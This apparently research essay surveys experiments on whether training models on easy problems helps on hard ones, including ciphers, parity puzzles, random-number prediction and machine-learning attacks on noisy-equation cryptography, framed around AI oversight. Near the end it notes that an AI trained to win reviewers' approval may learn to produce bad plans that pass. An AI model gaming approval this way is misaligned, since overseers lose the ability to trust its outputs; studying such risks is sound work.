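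Anthropic wrote in July that a year earlier language models could not break even the most basic ciphers, so their failure so far to break full AES or SHA-256 is weak evidence about what models will be able to break in 2028. Human specialists have failed for much longer, which is better evidence. That evidence is stronger for AES and SHA-256 than for HAWK, which far fewer people have studied. Matching 60 bits of a full SHA-256 hash still takes about 2⁶⁰ guesses with any published method.

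## Evidence from ordinary tasks that training on easy problems helps on hard ones

People who think cryptographic problems are poor stand-ins for real tasks assume that part of what makes ordinary tasks hard also appears in easier versions that people can label. Since 2023, researchers have checked this assumption by training language models on easy questions and then testing them on hard ones. Most found that the training helped, but they disagree about how much, and the benefit seems to have had several causes.

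### Third-grade science and college exams

The best-known early study is *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, by Peter Hase and three colleagues. Its main model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, is now several generations old. The researchers used four sets of questions: school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, yes-or-no trivia that requires combining facts, and arithmetic word problems. They gave the model either easy or hard examples, up to ten in a prompt or 160 in training, then tested it on hard questions.

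They measured difficulty in seven ways:

- school grade
- an expert's rating
- the type of thinking required, from remembering to evaluating
- length of the question
- length of the answer
- number of reasoning steps
- how poorly smaller models predicted the answer

The model was less accurate on harder questions by almost every measure of difficulty, but the measures correlated only weakly with one another. The result of an easy-to-hard experiment on ordinary questions can therefore depend on which questions the experimenter calls hard, whereas a cryptographic family has a single difficulty setting, such as key length.

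To score the benefit, Hase and colleagues calculated how much of the gain from hard training data a model gets from easy data:

share recovered = (easy-trained − unsupervised) / (hard-trained − unsupervised)

Each term is accuracy on the hard test, and "unsupervised" means the model had no examples. Suppose a model answers 50 percent of hard questions correctly without examples, 60 percent when given hard examples and 58 percent when given easy ones. The share recovered is (58 − 50) / (60 − 50), or 80 percent.

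The share was usually between 70 and 100 percent, though some estimates were very uncertain. It was 96 percent, plus or minus 10 percentage points, for school science split by grade, and 72 percent, plus or minus 93 points, for the trivia. The margin gets this wide when training on hard examples also helps little, because the formula divides by the gain from that training. The formula also causes trouble for problems on which nothing can be learned, discussed later.

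The benefit also shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On college questions, training on eighth-grade science examples recovered 74 percent of the gain, and even third-grade examples recovered 57 percent.

The model probably did not learn any physics from it. On the word problems, the same model got 5 percent right with no examples and 56 percent with eight solved examples of mixed difficulty in its prompt. Eight examples cannot teach a model arithmetic, so it must already have had most of the necessary skill. Hase and colleagues think that easy examples draw out knowledge a model already has. They also checked whether the examples merely showed the model how to lay out an answer. In three of four comparisons, the best real examples did significantly better than other prompts in the same format, including trivially simple ones.

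The researchers warn that they could not tell whether the test questions had appeared in the models' original training data. If they had, the models may have been repeating memorized answers. The researchers recommend using test questions that are private or were written after a model's training cutoff.

### Chess puzzles

OpenAI researchers report a weaker result with chess puzzles in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Each puzzle had an Elo rating based on how often people solved it. A player has an even chance of solving a puzzle at their own rating, about a 1 in 11 chance at 400 points higher, and about a 1 in 100 chance at 800 points higher.

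The researchers trained models from the GPT-4 family to find the first move of easy puzzles, usually on 50,000 of them. They tried six rating cutoffs for "easy", from 800 to 1300. They then tested the models on puzzles of all ratings and separately on those rated 2000 or more.

Averaged over all the test puzzles, the trained models beat the untrained ones. They often improved on puzzles well above the training range, up to a rating of about 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated at least 2000, they did no better than the untrained models, and sometimes slightly worse. Whatever they learned from easy puzzles helped with moderately harder ones and then ran out. (The ratings are an imperfect guide here, since they describe how hard people find the whole sequence of moves and the models only had to find the first.)

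The same appendix describes tests on ordinary language tasks. The researchers defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that reliably answered it. With the number of examples fixed and only correct labels, including harder training questions generally raised accuracy, though large models trained on easy questions often still did well.

### Graders trained on easy problems

A model may recognize a good solution to a hard problem even if it cannot write one. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* tested this on competition mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. The researchers trained some models to write solutions and others to grade them, using labeled examples only from levels 1 to 3.

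Training without hard examples hurt the writers only slightly. A 34-billion-parameter writer trained on easy problems solved 32.2 percent of the full test, compared with 35.4 percent for one trained on all levels. The graders were more useful. Sampling many solutions and weighting each by its grade produced better answers than a simple majority vote, and the advantage was larger on harder problems.

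They also used a grader to train a smaller writer by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts. The writer's accuracy on the full test rose from 28.8 to 34.0 percent, just above the previous best of 33.0 percent for a model trained on all levels. But most of this gain came from the easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1 to 53.8 percent. On levels 4 and 5 it rose from 14.9 to 16.0 percent, a difference of about three problems.

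The programming results are better evidence. The researchers trained a writer and a grader on introductory problems, then had the grader choose among 16 attempts at each interview-level problem. The chosen attempts solved 10.7 percent of these problems, compared with 3.3 percent for a single attempt. Extra attempts help only if the grader can pick out the good ones, so the grader must have learned something from introductory problems that applied to harder code.

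Another result shows why recovering a high share of the gain can mislead. When the training solutions were of lower quality, models trained to write solutions to easy problems did about as well as those trained on all levels. The researchers suspect that the models learned only the format from poor solutions, but also learned how to solve the problems from good ones. If models learn only the format from both easy and hard examples, easy examples will recover 100 percent of the gain.

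### Letting thousands of models set the difficulty

The most direct challenge to these early results came from Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test takers together. In their version, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

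1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has about a 73 percent chance. The researchers fitted this formula to public results from more than 4,000 models on each of six question sets. They sorted each set into ten equal groups by difficulty, then trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

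Training on easy groups of problems did not reliably help with hard ones. The gains shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and a wide gap could leave a model worse than before training. On one broad set of exam questions, models trained on the easiest group improved on nearby groups but did much worse from about the middle of the difficulty scale upward. On school science, almost no improvement carried over from easy to hard questions or from hard to easy ones. On arithmetic word problems, Qwen models showed moderate transfer and Llama models showed mostly none.

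Kordi and colleagues think the earlier studies overestimated transfer partly because they relied on human notions of difficulty, which poorly match what is difficult for models. The number of reasoning steps, for example, correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on the word problems but −0.08 on competition mathematics. A "hard" set chosen by people may therefore include many questions that are easy for models.

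This is a good criticism of claims about what models can learn, but it matters less for oversight, where a task is hard when people cannot label it reliably, even if the model can do it easily. A question with a wrong answer key would also tend to be placed in the hardest group, because good models would appear to get it wrong.

Kordi and colleagues also used models already trained to follow instructions, while the main model of Hase and colleagues had no such training. Easy examples may help much more with a model that lacks this training and doesn't yet use all the abilities it has. If so, both results could be right, and the earlier one, from Hase and colleagues, would be weak evidence of how far training on easy problems can extend a current model's abilities.

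### Longer problems of the same kind

Newer experiments avoid memorized answers by generating fresh problems. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, trained models on artificial word problems with one to five reasoning steps and tested them on up to 18. A Llama model with one billion parameters improved as follows after reinforcement learning:

| Steps in the problem | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
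|---|---|---|
| 5 (in training) | 39% | 90% |
| 6 | 16% | 87% |
| 8 | 18% | 71% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% |
| 11 or more | 3% | 27% |

This is much clearer evidence of learning, because the problems were new and the improvement on untrained lengths was large. The model seems to have learned a procedure it could repeat more times than the training problems required. But it did not learn the procedure perfectly. If each step had the same independent chance of error, 90 percent accuracy at five steps would imply 81 percent at ten, well above the 60 percent observed.

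The training method mattered more than the order of the problems. Reinforcement learning generally helped models that had some initial ability, while training them to imitate worked solutions sometimes made them worse at harder problems. Ordering the problems from easy to hard had no consistent advantage over random order.

In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), small models trained by reinforcement learning on levels 1 to 3 of a mathematics set did about as well as models trained on all five levels. One model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29.0 percent on level 4 when trained without the hard problems, compared with 12.5 percent when trained with them. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports that a model trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled by three rotations could also solve some scrambled by four or five. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*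 (2026), however, models that learned from a teacher model on only very easy or only very hard mathematics problems generally did worse than those given a mix.

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used 40 generators of mathematics problems to compare repeating a known procedure with finding a new idea. After reinforcement learning, Qwen models improved notably on harder versions of a familiar problem, though much less on the most complex versions. They improved only a little on problems that combined two separately learned skills, and hardly at all on problems that needed a new strategy.

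One example asks how many different n-letter words can be made from three letters when each letter is available n − 1 times. The training problems were small enough to count case by case, which becomes tedious as n grows. The insight is that unlimited letters would give 3ⁿ words, and the limit rules out only the three that repeat a single letter throughout, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3, or 240 for five-letter words. Stronger models have since found new ideas in research, including the symmetry that broke HAWK, but nobody has shown that they learned to do so from easy problems.

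### The same procedure in different words

A learned procedure may also fail to carry over when only the wording changes. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) used scheduling problems. Suppose getting out a lawnmower takes 5 minutes. Checking the gas then takes 5 minutes and checking the parts takes 15, but both can happen at once. After that, starting the mower takes 5 minutes and mowing takes 60. The shortest possible time is 85 minutes, the length of the longest chain of steps that must be done in order.

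The researchers wrote such problems in ordinary English, as graphs and as computer code. They trained models on one form and tested them on all three. Models trained on graphs or code did well in that form but did not reliably improve in English. Given an English problem, one model trained on graphs added up all the times, which in the lawnmower example would give 90 minutes.

Lin and colleagues then trained models on smaller problems and tested them on larger ones in the same form. Every training method worked except training on answers without reasoning. The models handled harder problems in a familiar form better than equally hard problems in a new form. A model trained on problems in graph form and then in English scored 78.2 percent in English, compared with 69.8 percent for the same amount of training in English alone.

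In real oversight, the hard tasks would often differ from the training tasks in type as well as difficulty. For example, people might label short factual questions and hope that the training carries over to long records of an AI agent's work. Experiments that change only difficulty probably overstate how well training would carry over in such cases.

### What carried over

A model can carry over at least four things from easy examples to hard problems: a procedure, a concept, the answer format, and the use of knowledge it already had. The word problems with extra steps are the clearest case of a procedure carrying over.

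Canavan and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked a random safe sequence of commands above a random malicious one 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some general notion of a correct answer seems to have carried over from numbers to security.

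But this notion was fragile. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was 67 percent. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method, including the probe trained on easy labels, followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth, which an overseer who could not check the answers might not notice.

*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reports that models could learn from mathematics problems they had failed to solve in 64 attempts once the researchers rewrote the problems in easier formats. The models also improved on the original open-ended versions. Because the training used the same problems, some of this improvement may have come from learning their answers.

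Knowledge the model already had probably explains much of the early success. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which uses no human labels, failed in a case where the model had no such knowledge. It could not discover a private preference, invented by the researchers, for poems that mention the sun. Models with little prior knowledge also tend to struggle with harder versions of a task. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), very small models were nearly perfect on familiar problems but failed on more deeply nested ones, though written-out reasoning almost always helped.

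A structureless family can share all four of these between easy and hard instances, but none of them removes the search:

| What carries over | What it could do for a 60-bit hash target |
|---|---|
| A procedure | Let the model run the hash function correctly and avoid repeating guesses |
| A concept | Tell the model what counts as a valid answer, which it can already check exactly |
| The answer format | Prevent it from losing credit for a correct answer |
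| Existing knowledge | Remind it of published attacks, none of which helps enough, but not of a fresh secret |

*DART* (2026) identifies the imbalance between valid and invalid solutions as a main obstacle to using learned algorithms on harder puzzles. Whoever sets a hash target can make this imbalance as large as they want.

These small benefits can still produce large gains at moderate difficulty. A model that can make a billion guesses at a 30-bit target, but wastes half of them on repeats, succeeds about 37 percent of the time. If practice on 10-bit targets teaches it to stop repeating guesses, its success rate rises to about 61 percent, although it has found no shortcut. At 60 bits, the same improvement raises its chance from about one in two billion to one in a billion, which no experiment would detect.

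### Telling the four apart

An experimenter could separate most of these effects with products of two primes that follow an invented rule. One prime, p, is random, and the other is the smallest prime above 3p. If p is 101, the other prime is 307 and the product is 31,007. A solver who knows the rule can divide the product by 3, take the square root, which gives about 101.7, and try the primes just below that. This works for very long numbers too.

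The experimenter would test copies of a model on long products that follow the rule, giving all of them a calculator and the same computing budget, but different examples beforehand:

| Examples given | What success, or a gain over the row above, would suggest |
|---|---|
| None | The model already knew a method that works and used it |
| Trivial products such as 15 = 3 × 5 | It needed the answer format, or a reminder of what it knew |
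| Small products of unrelated random primes | It learned or recalled a general factoring procedure |
| Small products that follow the rule | It learned the rule from easy examples |

The same examples should hardly help with equally long products of two random primes. Giving the untrained model many attempts at each problem would also be useful, because if it sometimes succeeds, training may only have made an existing ability more reliable.

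This design does not test whether a concept carries over from easy problems to hard ones, because multiplication shows whether a factor is correct. Testing that would require a task in which the model judges answers, such as spotting false political statements. One copy of the model would see easy examples with correct labels, and another would see the same examples with random labels. Canavan and colleagues included this comparison in their prompting tests. If the correct labels helped more, the model would have learned something beyond the format. The experimenter would then have to check whether the model was judging truth or political leaning.

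## Evidence from pseudorandom and cryptographic problems that networks learned

Researchers have also trained neural networks on problems designed to look random, including number generators, noisy equations and weakened ciphers. Training on easy examples sometimes made hard ones solvable, even when the easy examples seemed to contain nothing that would generalize. Whether easy examples help depends on what they have in common with the hard ones.

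### Predicting random-looking numbers

Many programs get their random numbers from a linear congruential generator. It multiplies the last number by a, adds c, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a modulus m:

x_{t+1} = (a·x_t + c) mod m.

With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a starting value of 1, the output is 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, and then the cycle repeats. Odd and even numbers alternate in this jumbled-looking list, and the remainders after division by 4 repeat the pattern 1, 0, 3, 2. When m is a power of two and the cycle is as long as possible, the lowest k binary digits repeat every 2^k steps.

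Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next number. The test sequences used values of a and c that were absent from training. The networks succeeded with moduli up to 2³², about 4.3 billion, when all sequences had the same modulus, and up to 2¹⁶ when the modulus was also new.

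The researchers worked out how the networks did this. With m = 2,048, a network's internal representation of the numbers separated odd from even, then sorted them by remainder after division by 4, and so on. To predict a number, the network relied most on the number 2^k places earlier, for the largest k that the sequence so far allowed, and copied its lowest k binary digits. Accuracy therefore jumped at positions 2, 4, 8 and so on. When the modulus was unknown, one component of the network tracked the largest number so far, which gives a rough estimate of m. When the researchers replaced that component's output with its output for a sequence of modulus 1,024, the network often predicted numbers below 1,024.

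A permuted congruential generator is harder to predict. It runs the same formula on a hidden number, then shifts, combines and rotates the binary digits and outputs only some of them. NumPy, a widely used Python library, uses one by default. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained networks on small versions with moduli from 2¹⁴ to 2²². The test again used values of a and c that the networks had not seen in training. The networks needed to see about ½√m numbers before their accuracy exceeded 90 percent, which is 128 numbers for a modulus of 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for 2²².

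NumPy's generator has a modulus of 2¹²⁸, so a network would need to see 2⁶³ numbers if the same rule held at that size. Tao and Barkeshli cite a specialized attack that recovers the hidden state from 64 outputs, although it assumes the attacker knows the multiplier and can take 20,000 processor-hours to run. A cryptanalyst can therefore exploit structure in the full-size generator that networks like these may still be unable to find. The generator is pseudorandom only in a loose sense, because it passes statistical tests but its designer did not intend it for cryptography.

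Training on smaller moduli greatly helped networks learn larger ones. At m = 2²⁰, a network that started from random weights was only 4 percent accurate at the 640th number after 75,000 training steps, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. A network that started from weights trained at 2¹⁸ learned much faster and became far more accurate. The second network did better still when a few of its training sequences, 1 percent at first and then fewer, came from the smaller modulus. The networks group numbers by the runs of zeros in their binary form, and Tao and Barkeshli attribute the benefit to this grouping, which stays useful as the modulus grows.

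The networks also trained on correct answers for the large modulus, so this is not easy-to-hard generalization. The small moduli made that training work within the budget.

### A puzzle that is hard only for some learners

Parity is a simpler puzzle in which one can calculate exactly what easy examples reveal. The setter secretly chooses k of n positions. Each example is a list of n bits, each +1 or −1, and its label is the product of the bits in the k secret positions. With n = 50 and k = 10, the setter has about 10 billion possible sets of positions to choose from.

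Linear algebra can find the hidden positions without trying every possibility. If +1 is written as 0 and −1 as 1, the label is 1 when the hidden positions contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i is hidden and 0 if it is not. Each example then gives a linear equation in these unknowns, with each sum replaced by its remainder after division by 2. With three positions, suppose the inputs 100, 110 and 011 all have label 1. The first input gives s₁ = 1. The second gives s₁ + s₂ = 1, so s₂ = 0. The third gives s₂ + s₃ = 1, so s₃ = 1. The hidden positions are 1 and 3. With 50 positions, about 50 examples are enough for Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, and ten more make success almost certain. A language model that can run code can do this without being trained on the task if it recognizes the problem.

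The same puzzle is very hard for a network that learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights in whatever direction slightly reduces its error. If the bits are uniformly random, the product of nine of the ten hidden bits matches the label exactly half the time, which is no better than chance. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, explain that a learner cannot tell how close a wrong guess is to the true set. They cite a lower bound on the computation that gradient methods of limited precision need, which grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of k. Researchers have constructed a network that escapes this limit, but it is very different from the networks in ordinary use.

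If the setter flips some of the labels at random, the puzzle becomes learning with errors with a modulus of 2. Elimination also fails here, because adding labels together compounds their errors. With 10 percent of the labels flipped, a sum of 25 labels is correct only about 50.2 percent of the time. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) says this noisy version is believed to be hard when the hidden set is a fixed share of all the bits. The best known algorithm takes 2^{O(n/log n)} time, which is nearly exponential. Noiseless parity is structureless for an ordinary network with a modest budget, but elimination solves it easily. Noisy parity seems to be hard for both once n is large.

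### How easy inputs give the secret away

An input with a single −1 is an easy example that reveals part of the secret, because its label is −1 only if that bit is part of the secret. Inputs that are mostly +1 reveal the secret in a similar way.

Suppose the bits are independent and each averages m, so each is +1 with probability (1 + m)/2. We can multiply the label by one of the bits and average the result over many examples. If the bit is hidden, it appears twice in the product and cancels, since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. That leaves k − 1 bits, whose product averages m^(k−1). If the bit is not hidden, the product contains k + 1 different bits and averages m^(k+1).

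For k = 10, the averages are:

| Average of each bit, m | Hidden bit | Any other bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.387 | 0.314 |
| 0.99 | 0.914 | 0.895 |

At m = 0.9, 10,000 examples give each average a typical error of about 0.01, so marking every bit whose average is above 0.35 would nearly always find all ten hidden positions. The gap between the averages is close to its maximum at m = 0.9, so even easier examples, as in the last row, are less informative. The method also tolerates noise, since mislabeling 10 percent of the examples only shrinks the averages at m = 0.9 to about 0.31 and 0.25. Biased examples can thus reveal the secret of a noisy parity problem that no known method solves efficiently from uniform examples.

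Cornacchia and Mossel tested whether a network could benefit from such examples. They hid 20 positions out of 100 and first trained the network on inputs in which each bit was +1 with probability 39/40, then switched to uniform inputs once it had learned these. The network learned the puzzle in 16,000 passes, while one trained only on uniform inputs was still no better than chance after 25,000. They also proved that, with suitable settings, a two-stage curriculum needs computation polynomial in n, with an exponent that does not depend on k.

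During the biased stage, however, the network's error on uniform inputs stayed at one half, and it fell quickly to zero only after the network trained on labeled uniform examples. The biased inputs contained two or three −1s on average, compared with 50 in the uniform ones, so the network had learned which bits mattered but not how to combine them on unfamiliar inputs. Anyone who extracted the hidden set from the easy, biased examples could have labeled every hard, uniform input correctly. But an experimenter who trained the network only on the biased inputs and measured only its accuracy on the uniform ones would have concluded that nothing carried over.

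A setter does not need to make easy examples if the training data already include some. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) trained two networks on the same mixture of biased and uniform inputs, but gave one of them the biased inputs first. They proved that when biased inputs are rare enough, a network that gets them first can learn in about n steps, while the same network trained in random order needs at least about n². The lower bound assumes some noise in the training steps and at least six hidden bits. In experiments with five hidden bits out of 100, putting the biased inputs first saved the most examples when 1 percent of the inputs were biased, but slowed training when half were.

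All of this depends on the easy and hard inputs sharing one hidden set. Cornacchia and Mossel also studied a puzzle they call a Hamming mixture, in which inputs with few +1s use one hidden set and inputs with many use another, so easy examples reveal the wrong set for the hard ones. They proved that for any curriculum with a fixed number of stages, there is a puzzle of this type that no ordinary fully connected network of polynomial size can learn in polynomially many steps of noisy gradient descent. They conjecture that a gradual curriculum covering every kind of input would work, because it would eventually include examples that use the second set.

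### Labels for the steps

Labels for intermediate steps can also make parity easy to learn. Suppose a teacher labels each example with the product of the first two hidden bits, then the first three, and so on up to all ten. The first step has 1,225 possible pairs, and a wrong pair has only about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the labels on all 20 of 20 random examples. Each later step adds one unknown bit, with at most 48 candidates. The learner tests fewer than 1,600 possibilities in total, instead of 10 billion.

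In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) trained transformers with half the input bits hidden. With 32 input bits, a network given only final answers had learned nothing after more than two million training steps, while one given the intermediate products learned easily. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update if it receives the true result of each earlier step during training. In their experiments with 32 hidden bits out of 64, a network that had to build on its own intermediate results accumulated errors, and its final answers stayed at chance. The network succeeded once the researchers added a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones were reliable.

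Networks can need intermediate steps even when the examples get harder gradually. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) used 20-bit inputs and let one more bit vary in each phase. A network that had to answer immediately did steadily worse as the hidden set grew, while one that was allowed more intermediate tokens as the task grew stayed nearly perfect through all 20 phases. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), a network trained with a curriculum that adjusted how much supervision it received learned to solve a chain of small parity problems from a limited number of examples.

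Wies and colleagues proved the much more general result that, with labels for enough intermediate steps, a network can efficiently learn any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned efficiently from final answers alone. The theorem needs a short calculation to label, so it does not show that step-by-step labels could teach a network to break a cipher. The setter of a hash problem chose the input and can prove that it is a right answer by displaying every step from the input to the hash. But nobody has a short calculation from the hash back to an input, so the setter has no steps to label that would show a solver how to find one.

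### Attacks on noisy equations

The machine-learning attacks on learning with errors use one secret for all their training examples. *SALSA* (2022) introduced the approach, which trains a transformer to predict the noisy result of an equation from its coefficients, then uses the partly trained network to find the secret. Suppose every entry of the secret is 0 or 1 and the modulus is q. Adding q/2 to one coefficient shifts the true result by q/2 if the matching entry is 1, and by nothing if it is 0. The attacker makes this change in many inputs and checks whether the network's predictions shift.

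The early results were modest. According to *SALSA VERDE* (2023), the original attack recovered secrets with up to 128 entries, of which only three or four were nonzero. There are about 10.7 million ways to place four 1s among 128 entries, so an ordinary computer could have tried them all. The attack also required millions of equations with the same secret, more than a real attacker is likely to have.

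Progress came from making the equations easier. The networks learn less well when the sum in an equation passes the modulus and wraps around one or more times. With a modulus of 17, eight 1s in the secret and coefficients no larger than 2, the sum never exceeds 16, so it wraps only when the noise occasionally pushes it past the edge. Ordinary statistical regression can then average out the noise and find the secret. Later versions of the attack make ordinary equations more like this with lattice reduction, a standard technique that combines equations to shrink their coefficients. The combined equations keep the same secret but have larger errors. An attacker can therefore make easy examples from about 4n intercepted equations, whereas the parity experiments needed a teacher to supply them.

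*Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) extended the method. Reduction leaves some coefficients large, and earlier networks failed if more than three nonzero entries of the secret fell in those positions. Larger training sets and repeated examples raised this limit to eight. In one setting, training for one pass over 200 million examples recovered none of four test secrets, while training for ten passes over the same data recovered three. The table shows the largest number of nonzero entries in any secret of 0s and 1s that each approach recovered. The "Cool and Cruel" attack guesses the difficult entries by brute force and finds the rest by regression.

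| Length of secret | Size of modulus | Earlier networks | Alfarano and colleagues | Cool and Cruel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12 bits | 8 | 14 | 12 |
| 256 | 20 bits | 33 | 70 | not reported |
| 512 | 28 bits | not reported | 12 | 12 |
| 512 | 41 bits | 63 | 75 | 60 |

Trying every secret with 75 ones among 512 entries would take about 10⁹¹ attempts, so the networks now do far better than exhaustive search could. But much of the work is done before the data reaches a network, and preparing the reduced equations took around 42 million processor-hours. The attack without a neural network also reaches similar sizes in the two settings with small moduli, which are the hardest. *TAPAS* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI attacks match or beat classical ones in some weakened settings. It counts Cool and Cruel as an AI attack because it uses regression, whereas Alfarano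 and colleagues do not count it as one, so the comparison depends partly on which attacks are classed as AI.

These settings are also easier than those in the main encryption standard based on such equations. The standard's secrets consist of small numbers that can be positive or negative and are mostly nonzero. An attack is also easier when the modulus is larger relative to the length of the secret. *NoMod* (2025) notes that the original attack became less effective as secrets grew longer or had more nonzero entries. Each trained network works for only one secret, so the attacker has to train again for a new one, which takes about five days on a single graphics processor.

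### Staged training on a weakened cipher

The smallest version of Speck, a cipher for small devices, encrypts 32 bits at a time in 22 rounds. In *Improving Attacks on Round-Reduced Speck32/64 Using Deep Learning* (2019), Aron Gohr trained networks to tell from two encrypted messages whether the originals differed in one chosen pattern or were unrelated. Every pair used a new random key, so there was no shared key to learn. The networks were right 92.9 percent of the time after five rounds, 78.8 percent after six and 61.6 percent after seven. A classical method using a full table of how differences spread through the cipher scored 91.1, 75.8 and 59.1 percent.

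Direct training failed at eight rounds, so Gohr retrained the seven-round network on a five-round task, starting from the difference most likely to appear three rounds into the full problem. He then trained it on eight rounds, where it reached 51.4 percent accuracy. An attacker can make use of even this small advantage by combining the evidence from many pairs. Networks trained on fewer rounds also helped Gohr recover keys from 11-round Speck with about 2³⁸ units of work, compared with 2⁴⁶ for the best earlier attack.

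Benamira, Gerault, Peyrin and Tan later studied what the networks had learned and built a method without a neural network that was almost as accurate. The networks had found a statistical flaw in the weakened cipher, which human analysts could then describe. Easy examples helped because the flaw was still present at eight rounds, though much fainter. *Meet-in-the-Filter and Dynamic Counting with Applications to Speck* (Biryukov and colleagues, 2022) extended classical attacks to 15 rounds, one more than Fluri and colleagues list. The full cipher has seven more rounds.

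### Shared and fresh secrets

Easy examples helped for different reasons in these experiments, and the hidden answer was not always the same for easy and hard instances:

| Problem | Secret | What easy examples could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Number generators | New a, c and starting value for each sequence | A method that exploits repeating digits |
| Parity with biased inputs | One hidden set throughout | The hidden set |
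| Hamming mixtures | Different sets for easy and hard inputs | Nothing about the second set |
| Noisy equations | One secret throughout | The secret |
| Eight-round Speck | New key for each pair | A flaw in the cipher |
| SHA-256 targets | New random input for each target | The public hashing procedure |

A fresh secret is therefore not enough to prevent learning. The number generators and weakened Speck used fresh secrets, but each had a weakness that a network could learn once and use on every instance.

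If the hash function is sound, fresh secrets do prevent a network from learning through practice to solve new targets. Suppose a network practiced on a million 10-bit SHA-256 targets and could then solve 60-bit targets with little compute. Anyone can make practice examples by hashing random inputs, so an attacker could train the same network and solve the 60-bit targets without any help. Training and solving together would be an attack on SHA-256. If the hash resists every attack that uses no more than that total compute, practice cannot have produced the ability. The total has to include training, since a long enough training run could produce a new attack, like the one that AI agents found on HAWK through mathematical research.

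This argument fails if easy and hard instances share a secret key, because only someone with the key can produce labeled examples. The examples may then contain information that the solver could not have generated alone, as the biased parity inputs do. They may also be useless in practice, since cryptographers believe that an attacker cannot feasibly recover the key of a full-strength cipher such as AES, even after seeing billions of messages along with their encrypted forms.

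The primes are normally chosen anew for each product, so small products reveal nothing about the primes in a large one, though they could still teach a solver a factoring method. With noisy equations, the setter chooses whether the easy and hard equations share a secret. If they do, a solver may be able to work it out from the easy ones. Otherwise, the solver can carry over only general methods, such as lattice reduction.

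## Search, insight and checking in science, strategy and code review

No check can establish whether a three-year research plan is good as quickly as one multiplication confirms that 211 × 251 equals 52,961. Reviewers can point out obvious mistakes, but the plan may depend on a measurement that nobody has tried. If the project fails, they may still disagree about whether to blame the plan or the people who carried it out.

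The number generators, parities and ciphers in the last section are like the multiplication, because a computer could mark every answer. How much they reveal about oversight depends on what makes real tasks hard, which is the subject of premise 3 in the poor-stand-in argument. One can split that difficulty into three parts. The cost of search is the work of going through candidate answers with the ideas the solver already has. A missing insight is a compact idea that would make the search much shorter. Checking cost is the work needed to decide whether a proposed answer is right. A rough formula combines them:

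total work = I + N × (g + c),

where N is the number of candidates the solver goes through, g is the work of producing one, c is the work of checking it, and I is the work of finding an insight that reduces N.

For a 60-bit hash target, N is about 10¹⁸, and producing and checking a candidate takes one run of the hash function. A processor doing ten billion runs per second would need almost four years to try that many candidates. For the research plan, N might be only 10, but trying ten plans in sequence, at three years each, would take 30 years. In the attack on HAWK, a small I greatly reduced N.

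The formula assumes that checks are correct, as they are for hashes and factors. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is good, and reviewers recognize the good one but also approve 1 percent of the others. They will approve about ten bad plans too, so an approved plan has about one chance in eleven of being good. Looking through more plans of the same quality doesn't improve those odds, and an AI system trained to win approval may get better at producing bad plans that pass, which can't happen in a structureless problem with an exact check.

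### Four thousand open problems

Mathematics has the best record of AI systems working on unsolved problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the results fell into 372 groups, about 9 percent of the total attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 groups as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions in special cases.

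Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of these results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues translate that very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000.

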